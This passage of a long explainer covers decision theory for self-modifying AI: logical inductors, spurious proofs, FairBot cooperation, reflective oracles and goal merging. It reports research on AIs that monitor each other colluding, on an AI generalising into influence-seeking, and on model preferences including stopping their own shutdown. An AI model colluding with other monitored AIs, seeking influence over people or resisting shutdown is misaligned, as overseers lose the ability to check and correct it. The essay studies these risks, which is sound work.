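
To see why, let φ be the claim that some slow program outputs an even number. Suppose φ costs 30 cents today, and the inductor expects φ's price to be either 90 cents or 10 cents after more computation. Let H be the statement that the later price will be 90 cents. By the first result, H should cost 25 cents today, because 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30.

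Now suppose the inductor doesn't trust itself. It thinks that even if it comes to believe φ with 90% confidence, φ will be true only 60% of the time. Then a share of "φ and H" costs only 60% of 25 cents, or 15 cents. A trader can buy one such share and sell 0.9 shares of H, with these results in cents:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buy one share of "φ and H" today | −15 | −15 |
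| Sell 0.9 shares of H today | +22.5 | +22.5 |
| Sell one share of φ later, if it costs 90 cents | +90 | 0 |
| Pay what it owes on H | −90 | 0 |
| Total | +7.5 | +7.5 |

The trader makes 7.5 cents whether or not φ is true, because if H is true, its share of "φ and H" pays exactly what it owes on the share of φ that it sold. It can repeat the trade as long as the inductor keeps making this kind of mistake. To prevent this, the inductor has to raise the price of "φ and H" to 22.5 cents, which means trusting its later belief at 90%.

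Self-reference requires one qualification. Let φ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the inductor's later probability is at least 50%, φ is false, so the inductor shouldn't believe φ in that case, despite that later probability. The exact theorem handles this with a gradual threshold, so that a probability barely above p hardly counts. An inductor can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still recognise that they will be wrong about certain paradoxical sentences.

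*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of this work by the same team, states that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning. This trust is stronger than any a proof-based agent can have in its own theory, because it covers beliefs that the inductor hasn't formed yet and can't predict. It is also a matter of degree, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it.

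### What the guarantees leave out

All these theorems describe the long run, so they allow absurd beliefs on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that hasn't yet learned how "and" works. On day 17 it might give "φ and ψ" a probability of 12% but ψ only 1%, which would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ. The market would still meet the criterion even if its first million days of prices were replaced with nonsense, because traders can make only a limited profit in that time.

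There is also no general way to calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every degree of confidence, a day after which the theorem's probability would stay above that level. We could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for a day on which φ's probability is at or below a level it should already have passed for good. If φ isn't a theorem, its probability doesn't approach 1, so the second search must eventually succeed. One of the searches would always succeed, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

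The algorithm is also extremely slow, because each day it tries one set of prices after another against a growing collection of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. They see it as an ideal model that may inspire practical methods, and they note that earlier theories of prediction have been useful in this way even though they were uncomputable.

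Even if a computable reasoner is impractical, a proof that it can trust its future beliefs shows that self-reference alone doesn't make such trust impossible for a machine. The proof doesn't show that any AI we could build has this trust or would deserve it.

### Would a logical inductor approve its successor?

In simple cases, self-trust is enough for an inductor to leave a decision to its future self. Suppose it can have either 40 cents or a bet that pays $1 if φ is true, where φ is the claim about the slow program. If it has to choose today, it takes the 40 cents, because the bet is worth only 30. If it can let its later self choose, there is a 25% chance that it will come to believe φ with 90% confidence and take the bet, and a 75% chance that it will take the 40 cents. Since it trusts its later belief, it values this arrangement at

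0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 40 = 52.5 cents.

It therefore prefers to let its later self decide, without knowing which option that self will choose. This fits the Vingean principle.

Researchers have not been able to use this to prove that agents built from logical inductors tile. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two posts on the subject from about 2018 by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. In 2025 Demski and colleagues, whose work on tiling with expected utility is discussed above, still had only conjectures about using logical inductors for tiling.

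This is difficult partly because the theorems cover the inductor's own later beliefs, whereas a successor might set its prices by a different method. An inductor can learn to rely on an outside source, much as the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them, but a newly designed successor has no record to check. The theorems also concern long sequences of similar questions, in which early mistakes don't matter. An AI may decide only once whether to hand over control to a particular successor, and that decision could be one of the early mistakes.

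A logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't choose actions, so to make it an agent we have to add a rule for making decisions. In the bet example, the slow program's output doesn't depend on what the inductor believes or does. But when an agent evaluates a rewrite of itself, the outcome usually depends on its later actions, which depend on its beliefs. To compare its options, the agent may also have to ask what would happen if its program gave an output that it provably doesn't give. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well an inductor answers such questions.

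## Agents that reason about their own next action

To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each of them, although it will take only one. If it can also predict which one it will take, that prediction may change its choice or distort what it expects from the alternatives.

### Reading a prediction of oneself

A device with a red lamp and a green lamp could be built to read a card predicting which lamp it will light, then light the other one. No card can be right, however simple the device is. An onlooker who sees the card can easily predict the lamp, but only because the device doesn't read the onlooker's prediction.

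Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even if physics were deterministic, no calculating machine could predict everything about its own future. Donald MacKay, a British brain researcher, applied a similar idea to people in 1960. Suppose a scientist predicts my next choice from the state of my brain. If I came to believe the prediction, my brain would no longer be in the state the scientist started from. So the prediction can be right as long as nobody tells me about it, but I wouldn't have to accept it if someone did.

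Not every device is this awkward. With two lamps, there are four ways to respond to a card:

| What the device does | Cards that turn out right |
|---|---|
| Always lights red | Red |
| Always lights green | Green |
| Lights the lamp on the card | Red or green |
| Lights the other lamp | None |

If an agent goes along with predictions, an accurate predictor can control it by choosing which of the correct predictions to reveal, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. But the agent has some power too, because it chooses how to respond to predictions.

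An agent that reasons about its own next action is both the predictor and the device being predicted. It can know what it will do, as long as this knowledge doesn't make it do something else. The difficulty is then in reasoning about the actions it knows it won't take.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that makes this choice by looking for proofs. It has its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever amount it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

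if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars.

The agent takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. If the search is long enough, it takes the five, even though this rule looks foolproof. To see why, let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the five.
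2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true too. In logic, an if-then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's theory can prove this from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

The first four lines show only that a proof of S would make S true. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof. (Since the agent's search is limited, line 5 strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which we will come to.)

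"If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense because the agent doesn't take the ten, so the theory hasn't proved anything false. The agent won't find a mistake by thinking longer, and it never takes the ten, so it never sees what would happen. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The agent needed to know what *would* happen if it took the ten, which the "if" of ordinary logic doesn't express.

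Probability theory has a similar problem. The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate how likely each outcome is given that the agent takes it, which means dividing by the probability that the agent takes it. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, the calculation gives 0/0.

An AI deciding whether to merge two goals could make the same mistake. If it can prove that it will keep them separate, it can prove anything about what happens if it merges them, including that the result is a disaster.

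### Doing what one has proved one won't do

One repair is to have the agent search for a proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest proofs, and then take the better action. In this simple world, it finds the honest proof first and takes the ten. But if the same payment were computed in a much more complicated way, the honest proof would get longer, while a spurious proof could bypass the complications and stay short.

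A better repair makes the agent behave like the contrary device. Before comparing its options, it searches for a proof that it won't take the ten, and if it finds one, it takes the ten immediately. It then does the same for the five. Decision theorists have nicknamed this rule "playing chicken with the universe". It blocks the spurious proof as follows:

1. Suppose the theory proves "if I take the ten, I get nothing".
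2. It also proves "if I take the ten, I get $10", from the code of the world.
3. These can't both happen, so it proves "I don't take the ten".
4. The agent finds this proof and takes the ten.
5. The theory can reproduce the calculation that led to this, so it also proves "I take the ten". It is therefore inconsistent.

So if the theory is consistent, the agent never finds the spurious proof. Any other proof that would make the agent take the five also gives the wrong payment for the ten, so the same argument rules it out. The agent takes the ten and never has to carry out its threat.

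The rule has several drawbacks. The initial search has to be long enough to cover the combined proof in line 3, which may be impractical in a complicated world. The agent also can't prove what it will do before it does it, although an outsider with more time still can. And the threat is dangerous if the theory is wrong. A robot with a faulty axiom about its steering might prove that it won't drive off a bridge, and would then try to drive off it.

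Demski and Garrabrant argue that a realistic agent is not safe just because it can never be certain of its hardware. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the notes can still find the spurious proof in that 95% of cases. They also describe an agent that always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too, so it expects the right path to be terrible, whatever is actually there.

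In a probabilistic version of playing chicken, an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one. The agent occasionally tries every action, so it can learn from experience what each one leads to. But it has to make some bad choices on purpose, and what it learns can be misleading. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might not foresee a rare, random theft, or might not think it worth punishing. The agent could then learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though it wouldn't get the job if it stole regularly.

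People have no trouble taking the $10, even when they hold absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five". Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet knows how to formalise.

### Two programs that wait for each other

Löb's theorem can also lead to a better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Their payoffs might be:

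| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| **You defect** | You get 3, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get 1 more by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

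Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004, using a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both programmers submit it, neither can gain by switching to something else. But if one programmer adds a harmless comment to the code, both programs defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does would be more flexible, but two programs that both try this never finish.

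Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. But let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". PA proves each of these lines:

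1. □B → A, from the first program's code.
2. □A → B, from the second program's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. As with the $5 note, a proof of the statement would make it true, but this time we want it to be true.

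If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A programmer who replaces one of a pair of FairBots therefore gets 2 if the replacement and the remaining FairBot both cooperate, and at most 1 otherwise. This makes the pair an equilibrium, a result that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives from Löb's theorem.

FairBots don't have to share any code to cooperate. They can even use theories that contradict each other, such as PA plus "PA is consistent" and PA plus "PA is inconsistent", because both include the proof in PA. The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Two programs that cooperate *unless* they can prove that their opponent defects will both defect, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The proof is the five lines above with "cooperates" replaced by "defects".

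FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. It needs the stronger theory to prove that FairBot defects against a constant defector, because FairBot does so only when PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA, if consistent, can't prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA. PrudentBot can then cooperate with FairBot and with copies of itself, while defecting against unconditional cooperators.

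### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

The version of FairBot above has no limit on its search, so it could never conclude that no proof exists and then defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, limits the search to proofs of at most k symbols and asks what two copies would do. It seems that each search would end without finding a proof, so both would defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either expected this or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

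Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k.

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose f(k) grows sufficiently faster than log k. If the theory proves "for every k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k)", then there is a number m for which it proves "for every k above m, p(k)".

The logarithm is there because, as with bounded consistency, applying a general proof to a particular k adds little more than the roughly log k symbols needed to write k down. The exact condition on f also allows for the length of a proof that a proof exists. For large k, all the proofs the argument refers to therefore fit within the limit.

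Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds with f(k) = k. The two copies therefore cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Critch extends this to programs with different code and different limits. They cooperate if each program cooperates when it finds a proof of the other's cooperation, and if its limit increases with the length of the other's code, since a proof about a longer program may have to be longer.

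These programs are finite but too slow to be practical, because they may have to check every text of up to k symbols. They also raise a puzzle about choice. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Each has already proved that the other will cooperate, so what one prints can't affect the other. Yet neither could gain by printing "defect" at the last moment, because a program that did this would not be FairBot, and its opponent, having read its code, would not have cooperated. Critch concludes that a program whose opponent can read its code shouldn't treat its decision as independent of the opponent's.

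### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch's argument works for any proof system that meets certain assumptions about efficiency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies one system in full and proves the properties the argument needs. For example, earlier work assumed that the effort of checking a proof inside the system is proportional to the proof's length. The paper shows that the effort grows at most like the 16th power of the length, which is still good enough. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof, and Lean has checked them all.

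They also settle the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit, defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection.

In this proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and vice versa. If both programs made the same choice when they met, swapping the labels would give a match between the same two programs in which both made the opposite choice. One match can't have two results, so the programs must choose differently. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

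Duclaux and colleagues also correct an earlier claim about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had stated that this program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, but it defects against everyone when its proof-search limit is large enough. If there is a proof that the program defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" also has a proof, because its "if" part is false, and so the program defects. By Löb's theorem, it therefore does defect. The proof is spurious in the same way as the one in the $5 note example, and even specialists can easily miss such proofs.

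Some matches remain open because they depend on how hard it is to prove that a search fails. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. This program defects, but no proof of that has k symbols or fewer, since the program would have found the proof and cooperated. So the failure of a search can't always be proved within the search's own length limit.

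Suppose DupocBot meets a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. The program's search for a proof fails, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to prove within k symbols that a search of the same size fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that if their system had such a proof, it could also prove the bounded consistency statement Con(n) in only about n symbols. As far as they know, nobody has determined whether the system can prove Con(n) in so few symbols.

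### Programs that only partly know each other

Real AIs rarely have each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore ran experiments with eight programs, each of which receives only the probabilities that its opponent is each of the eight. A program cooperates if, given these probabilities, it is likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it could identify that opponent. The team then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common.

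In one series, the programs required a probability of at least 80%. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, mutual defection was the only equilibrium. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a higher probability needed more information to cooperate, and those that required certainty needed to identify their opponents exactly.

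Duclaux and colleagues study this because people may have AIs check on each other, and cooperation between those AIs would then be collusion. They suggest that designers could make collusion less likely by controlling what the AIs can learn about each other. This is plausible, but eight very simple programs are limited evidence for it. The sharp thresholds also depend on the assumption that the unresolved proofs don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears when the programs have enough information, but not at a single threshold.

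### An oracle that can't be contradicted

In some games, any definite prediction of the players' choices gives one of them a reason to choose differently. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If the first is going to choose heads and the second can predict this, the second will choose tails. But if the first can predict that the second will choose tails, it will choose tails too. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed that a machine can perfectly predict its opponents only when it is not also playing against them.

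A device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs doesn't help, because it can't in general predict programs that use the device. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define the idealised oracle from the button example, which can answer questions about its own users. A *reflective oracle* takes a program M that outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p, and answers the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" by these rules:

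- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The last rule makes the oracle possible. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

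1. If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes. Then q would be 1, and 1 − q would be 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer no. Then q would be 0, and 1 − q would be 1, a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time, which the last rule allows.

If M asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers yes 70% of the time and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. M does the opposite of every answer, but it never proves the oracle wrong, because both answers are acceptable when the probability is exactly p. A program can approximate any probability to any desired precision by asking about one fraction after another, but it can never find the exact value. The theory with a symbol for its own probabilities avoided contradiction in much the same way.

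Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, and use it to build agents that make each decision by asking it one question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, each between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if no. In the choice between the two notes, suppose action 1 is taking the ten, with a utility of 1, and action 0 is taking the five, with a utility of 0.5. Then E outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the ten.

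Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem of the $5 note rather than really solving it. They give the agent a separate program that specifies what each action would cause, so the agent never has to derive those effects from a world in which it takes only one of the actions.

The oracle is more useful when several agents interact. Each can treat the others as an ordinary part of its environment without getting caught in an endless loop, because it asks the oracle one question instead of running the others' code. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each chooses heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle. Unlike FairBots, they defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because each considers only the effects of its own action.

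### Learning about a world that contains oneself

These agents start out knowing how their world works, including the other agents in it. An agent that has to learn this needs initial beliefs that give some probability to what the others will actually do, a condition that game theorists call a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to satisfy because the others are learning too. Suppose two agents each give some probability to every strategy in the same large class. The best strategy for one of them may lie outside that class, and if it uses that strategy, the other will have given no probability to what it faces.

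In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve this with reflective oracles. The class of strategies that programs can carry out with such an oracle includes every computable strategy, as well as the best strategies for agents whose beliefs cover the whole class. Earlier theorems that seemed to rule out such a class don't apply, because they assume that for every random strategy in the class there is a deterministic one whose every move the random strategy might also make. The oracle allows a strategy that breaks this assumption. At step t, the strategy uses the oracle to find out what program number t would do and does the opposite, so it is certain to differ from every deterministic program at some step.

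Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. Each player periodically picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how strongly it believes each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Over time, the probability that a player is responding almost optimally to the others approaches 1. A program can approximate a suitable oracle by making a series of guesses that converge to the right values, though it can't compute how close its guesses are.

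But all the players have to consult the same oracle. A game can have several equilibria, and different oracles can lead to different ones, so a shared oracle settles in advance some of what the players would otherwise have to work out about each other. AIs built by different companies to make predictions in different ways would not have a shared oracle to help them.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go a step further by having an agent learn about itself as it learns about everything else. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent, and it predicts its own next action along with its next observation. What it learns about itself can then tell it something about others. Suppose that it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an agent that makes the same choice as it does with probability s. With the payoffs above, it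 expects these amounts:

- If it cooperates, 2s.
- If it defects, s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s.

Cooperating is better if s is greater than 3/4. Against an exact copy, s is 1, so the agent cooperates.

Unlike FairBot, this agent needs neither its opponent's code nor any proofs. It also has a reason to expect other agents to resemble it, because it favours simple hypotheses, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues see a similarity to present AI systems, which can predict both actions and observations and may share an underlying model.

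Many decision theorists would object that the agent would do better to defect, because its choice doesn't cause its opponent's. The case for cooperating is also weaker than it was for FairBot, because this agent relies on an estimate of similarity that might be wrong, whereas two FairBots can't make different choices. An opponent could exploit the agent by resembling it until the stakes were high and then defecting.

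Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, each agent eventually does nearly as well as it can *according to its own beliefs*. Experience corrects an agent's beliefs about the actions it takes, but its beliefs about other actions may stay wrong. An agent that always defects gets no evidence of how its copy would behave if the agent cooperated, so it could go on defecting because of a false belief it never tests, just as the agent with the two notes never learns what the ten is worth.

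## Merging conflicting goals with a partial self-model

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI with a planning module on top of its reflexes. The AI needs some rule for which of them is in control. The planner will be worse at most tasks at first, so early in training the rule should nearly always favour the reflexes. It should shift towards the planner as the planner improves, but it may never shift completely, and the AI will then sometimes act on a reflex when its planner would have done something else. Alexander compares this to someone who craves Doritos while trying not to eat them, and he thinks weak-willed AIs may well arrive before single-minded ones.

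Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how such conflicts might end. An agent that replaces several values with a simpler one has to trade simplicity against preserving its existing values, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarians strongly favour simplicity. They replace many moral intuitions with a concern for welfare and accept some conclusions that most people reject. Someone who extends their concern for the people around them to strangers keeps much more of their existing values. In an AI, training could simplify the values gradually, or the AI could work out for itself which new values would best fit the old ones. The outcome may be bad. Ngo suggests that an AI that had learned to appear trustworthy and to develop emotional connections with people might merge these into the goal of gaining influence over people.

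A commenter on Ngo's post doubts that an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, even if W is a simple rule that generates all three. The commenter argues that when its values conflict, the agent can add them up and do whatever gets the highest total. Ngo replies that real values are often too vague to add up. Someone who thinks lying is wrong and hurting people is wrong may have no procedure for cases where only a lie would avoid hurting someone, and may never have settled what counts as a lie. Systematising the values supplies a procedure, but it may change them a good deal.

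In Alexander's AI, there may be no adding up at all, because only one part acts at a time.

### The parcel on the hill

A hypothetical electric robot collects parcels. An energy-saving reflex controls it while it drives its route. At the end of the route, a planner takes over and compares the parcels on board with the list. One parcel is at a house on a hill, and collecting it on the way would use 1 kWh, so the reflex skips it. The planner detects that the parcel is missing and sends the robot back, which uses 3 kWh. The robot gets the parcel but uses 2 kWh more than if it had stopped the first time, and it does the same the next day.

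Each choice implies an exchange rate between parcels and energy. The reflex gives up a parcel to save 1 kWh, so it values a parcel at less than 1 kWh. The planner spends 3 kWh to get the parcel, so it values it at more than 3 kWh. Let's say the two rates are 0.5 and 4. Either would be fine on its own, and the loss occurs only because the robot switches between them. A robot with a single rate skips the parcel only if the rate is below 1 and goes back for it only if the rate is above 3. No number is both, so any single rate ends the loss:

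| Value of a parcel, in kWh | On the way | If it has missed the parcel | Energy normally used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Skips it | Leaves it | 0 |
| Between 1 and 3 | Collects it | Leaves it | 1 |
| More than 3 | Collects it | Goes back | 1 |
| 0.5 on the way, 4 afterwards | Skips it | Goes back | 3 |

To find such a rate, the robot needs to know the two rates it has now and the rule for which part is in control. From the rule, it can work out that both rates apply to the same parcel, one after the other. It could get all of this from a log of its trips. It doesn't need to know how the reflex works, predict everything it will do tomorrow, or prove that all its conclusions are true. It does have to trust its estimates of how much energy a detour takes, but both parts already relied on those.

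Despite Rice's theorem, the robot can know how it will behave after the change. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out in their paper on tiling agents that an AI that rewrites itself can restrict itself to programs it can understand. The robot's old reflex might be a neural network it can't understand, but the replacement, "collect the parcel if this takes less than 2 kWh", fits on one line, and the robot can prove in two steps that this rule never makes it skip this parcel and then go back for it.

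### Why the merged goal is a weighted sum

The robot's problem resembles one in economics, where a society has to combine its members' preferences. John Harsanyi proved the main result in 1955, and it applies equally well to the parts of an agent. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) summarises the result.

By Harsanyi's theorem, a merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of its parts' utilities if two conditions hold. First, the merged agent and each of its parts maximise their own expected utility. Second, whenever one option is at least as good as another for every part, it is at least as good for the merged agent, and strictly better if it is strictly better for some part.

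Here is the idea of the proof for two parts:

1. Every gamble gives the parts a pair of expected utilities, (x₁, x₂). If two gambles give the same pair, each is at least as good as the other for both parts, so the merged agent is indifferent between them.
2. The merged agent's expected utility therefore depends only on the pair. Call it F(x₁, x₂).
3. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles gives each part the average of its two expected utilities. It also gives the merged agent the average of its own two. The same holds for a biased coin, with weighted averages.
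4. So F of an average is always the average of the F's. The only functions with this property have the form F(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c.
5. If some change helps one part without affecting the other, the merged agent has to prefer it, so that part's weight is positive.

The constant c makes no difference to any choice. For the robot, let w be the planner's weight and 1 − w the reflex's. The merged robot then values a parcel at

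0.5(1 − w) + 4w = 0.5 + 3.5w kWh.

The robot collects the parcel on the way if w is more than 1/7, and would go back for a missed one if w is more than 5/7. Both parts rank collecting the parcel on the way above the old behaviour of going back for it, because the robot gets the same parcel for less energy. If w is less than 1/7, the robot never collects the parcel, which the planner ranks even lower than going back for it. So a merger that leaves neither part worse off must give the planner a weight of at least 1/7.

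Pivato and Tchouante point out that the theorem assumes known, objective probabilities, which many situations don't have. The parts may then disagree about the facts as well as about what matters. Suppose the reflex favours a detour because it treats the road as downhill, and the planner favours it because it expects a parcel there. If each has good evidence against the other's belief, the robot might conclude from all the evidence that the road is uphill and there is no parcel. It should then reject a detour that both parts favour, which violates the theorem's second assumption. Parts that share a map of the world avoid this problem, but a reflex may have built-in assumptions that aren't on the map.

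### What the log doesn't settle

The robot can't work out which weights to use from the parts' rates alone. Even equal weights can give opposite answers depending on the unit, and a utility function has no natural unit. Measured in energy, the reflex's rate of 0.5 and the planner's rate of 4 average to 2.25 kWh per parcel, so the robot collects the parcel on the way. Measured in parcels, the same rates are 2 and 0.25 parcels per kWh, which average to 1.125. A parcel is then worth only about 0.89 kWh, so the robot skips it. The robot can't discover which unit to use by studying itself more closely.

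Ngo thinks that negotiations between an agent's parts could produce very unequal weights, leaving some parts with almost no power. His example is someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful.

The robot may also have parts it hasn't found. Suppose a third part slows it down near schools, but only when children are present, and the log covers only the summer holidays. A merger based on the log gives this part no weight. If the new rule controls all of the robot's behavior, the robot will drive past the school at full speed when the children return in September. By Rice's theorem, there is no general test for whether the robot's list of parts is complete.

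Even a part that the robot knows about might not survive. Ngo describes a process he calls value concretization, in which values become narrower instead of broader. If an AI has merged all but one of its values into a single simple value, the unmerged value accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity. Pressure towards simplicity could then remove that value.

Exchange rates may also change from one situation to another, which researchers have begun to test in language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits utility functions to models' choices between pairs of outcomes and argues that models develop coherent value systems as they get larger. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests whether those values stay the same when a model is put to a different use. It first shows that the deployment context shifts models' preferences between countries. In the next experiment, each model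 compares every pair of 50 outcomes in five contexts, ten times in each order, for a total of 122,500 choices per model. The outcomes involve animals, human lives, money and the model itself (for example, the model stops its own shutdown).

For each context, the researchers give every outcome a score and a noise level, chosen to fit how often the model prefers one outcome to another. They set the score of "no change" to zero in all five contexts so they can compare exchange rates as well as rankings. They conclude that context reshapes models' values as well as their preferences. So an AI that measured its exchange rates in one context couldn't assume they would hold in another.

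The rate can reasonably vary, since medicine may well be worth a longer trip than socks. But suppose the merged robot values the same parcel at 0.5 kWh when its battery is low and at 4 kWh when its battery is full. It skips the parcel, recharges, and goes back for it, so the old conflict has returned within what looks like a single goal.

### Whether a coherent agent has to merge its goals

Philosophers use losses like the robot's to argue about what rationality requires. In a money-pump argument, an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face (Johan Gustafsson, *Money-Pump Arguments*, 2022). For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for one exchange after another and finish with what they had at the start. Many people in AI safety have concluded that a sufficiently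 advanced AI will maximise a single utility function, since otherwise it would waste resources.

In 2019 the alignment researcher John Wentworth described an alternative in *Why Subagents?*. His example is a committee that changes its pizza order only if both its members agree. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, so the committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It has no preference between the two, but nobody can charge it for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with. Wentworth showed that committees with this rule can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He suggested that such a committee may describe people better than a single utility function does.

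A veto would also stop the robot's losses, without a common exchange rate between its two parts. Suppose the robot's route includes the parcel, and the route can change only if the reflex and the planner both favor the change. The reflex favors skipping the parcel but the planner does not, so the robot keeps to its route and uses 1 kWh to collect the parcel.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a co-author, argues that a committee with vetoes misses opportunities that all its members would welcome. The members are now called John and David, and their utilities for three toppings are:

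| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

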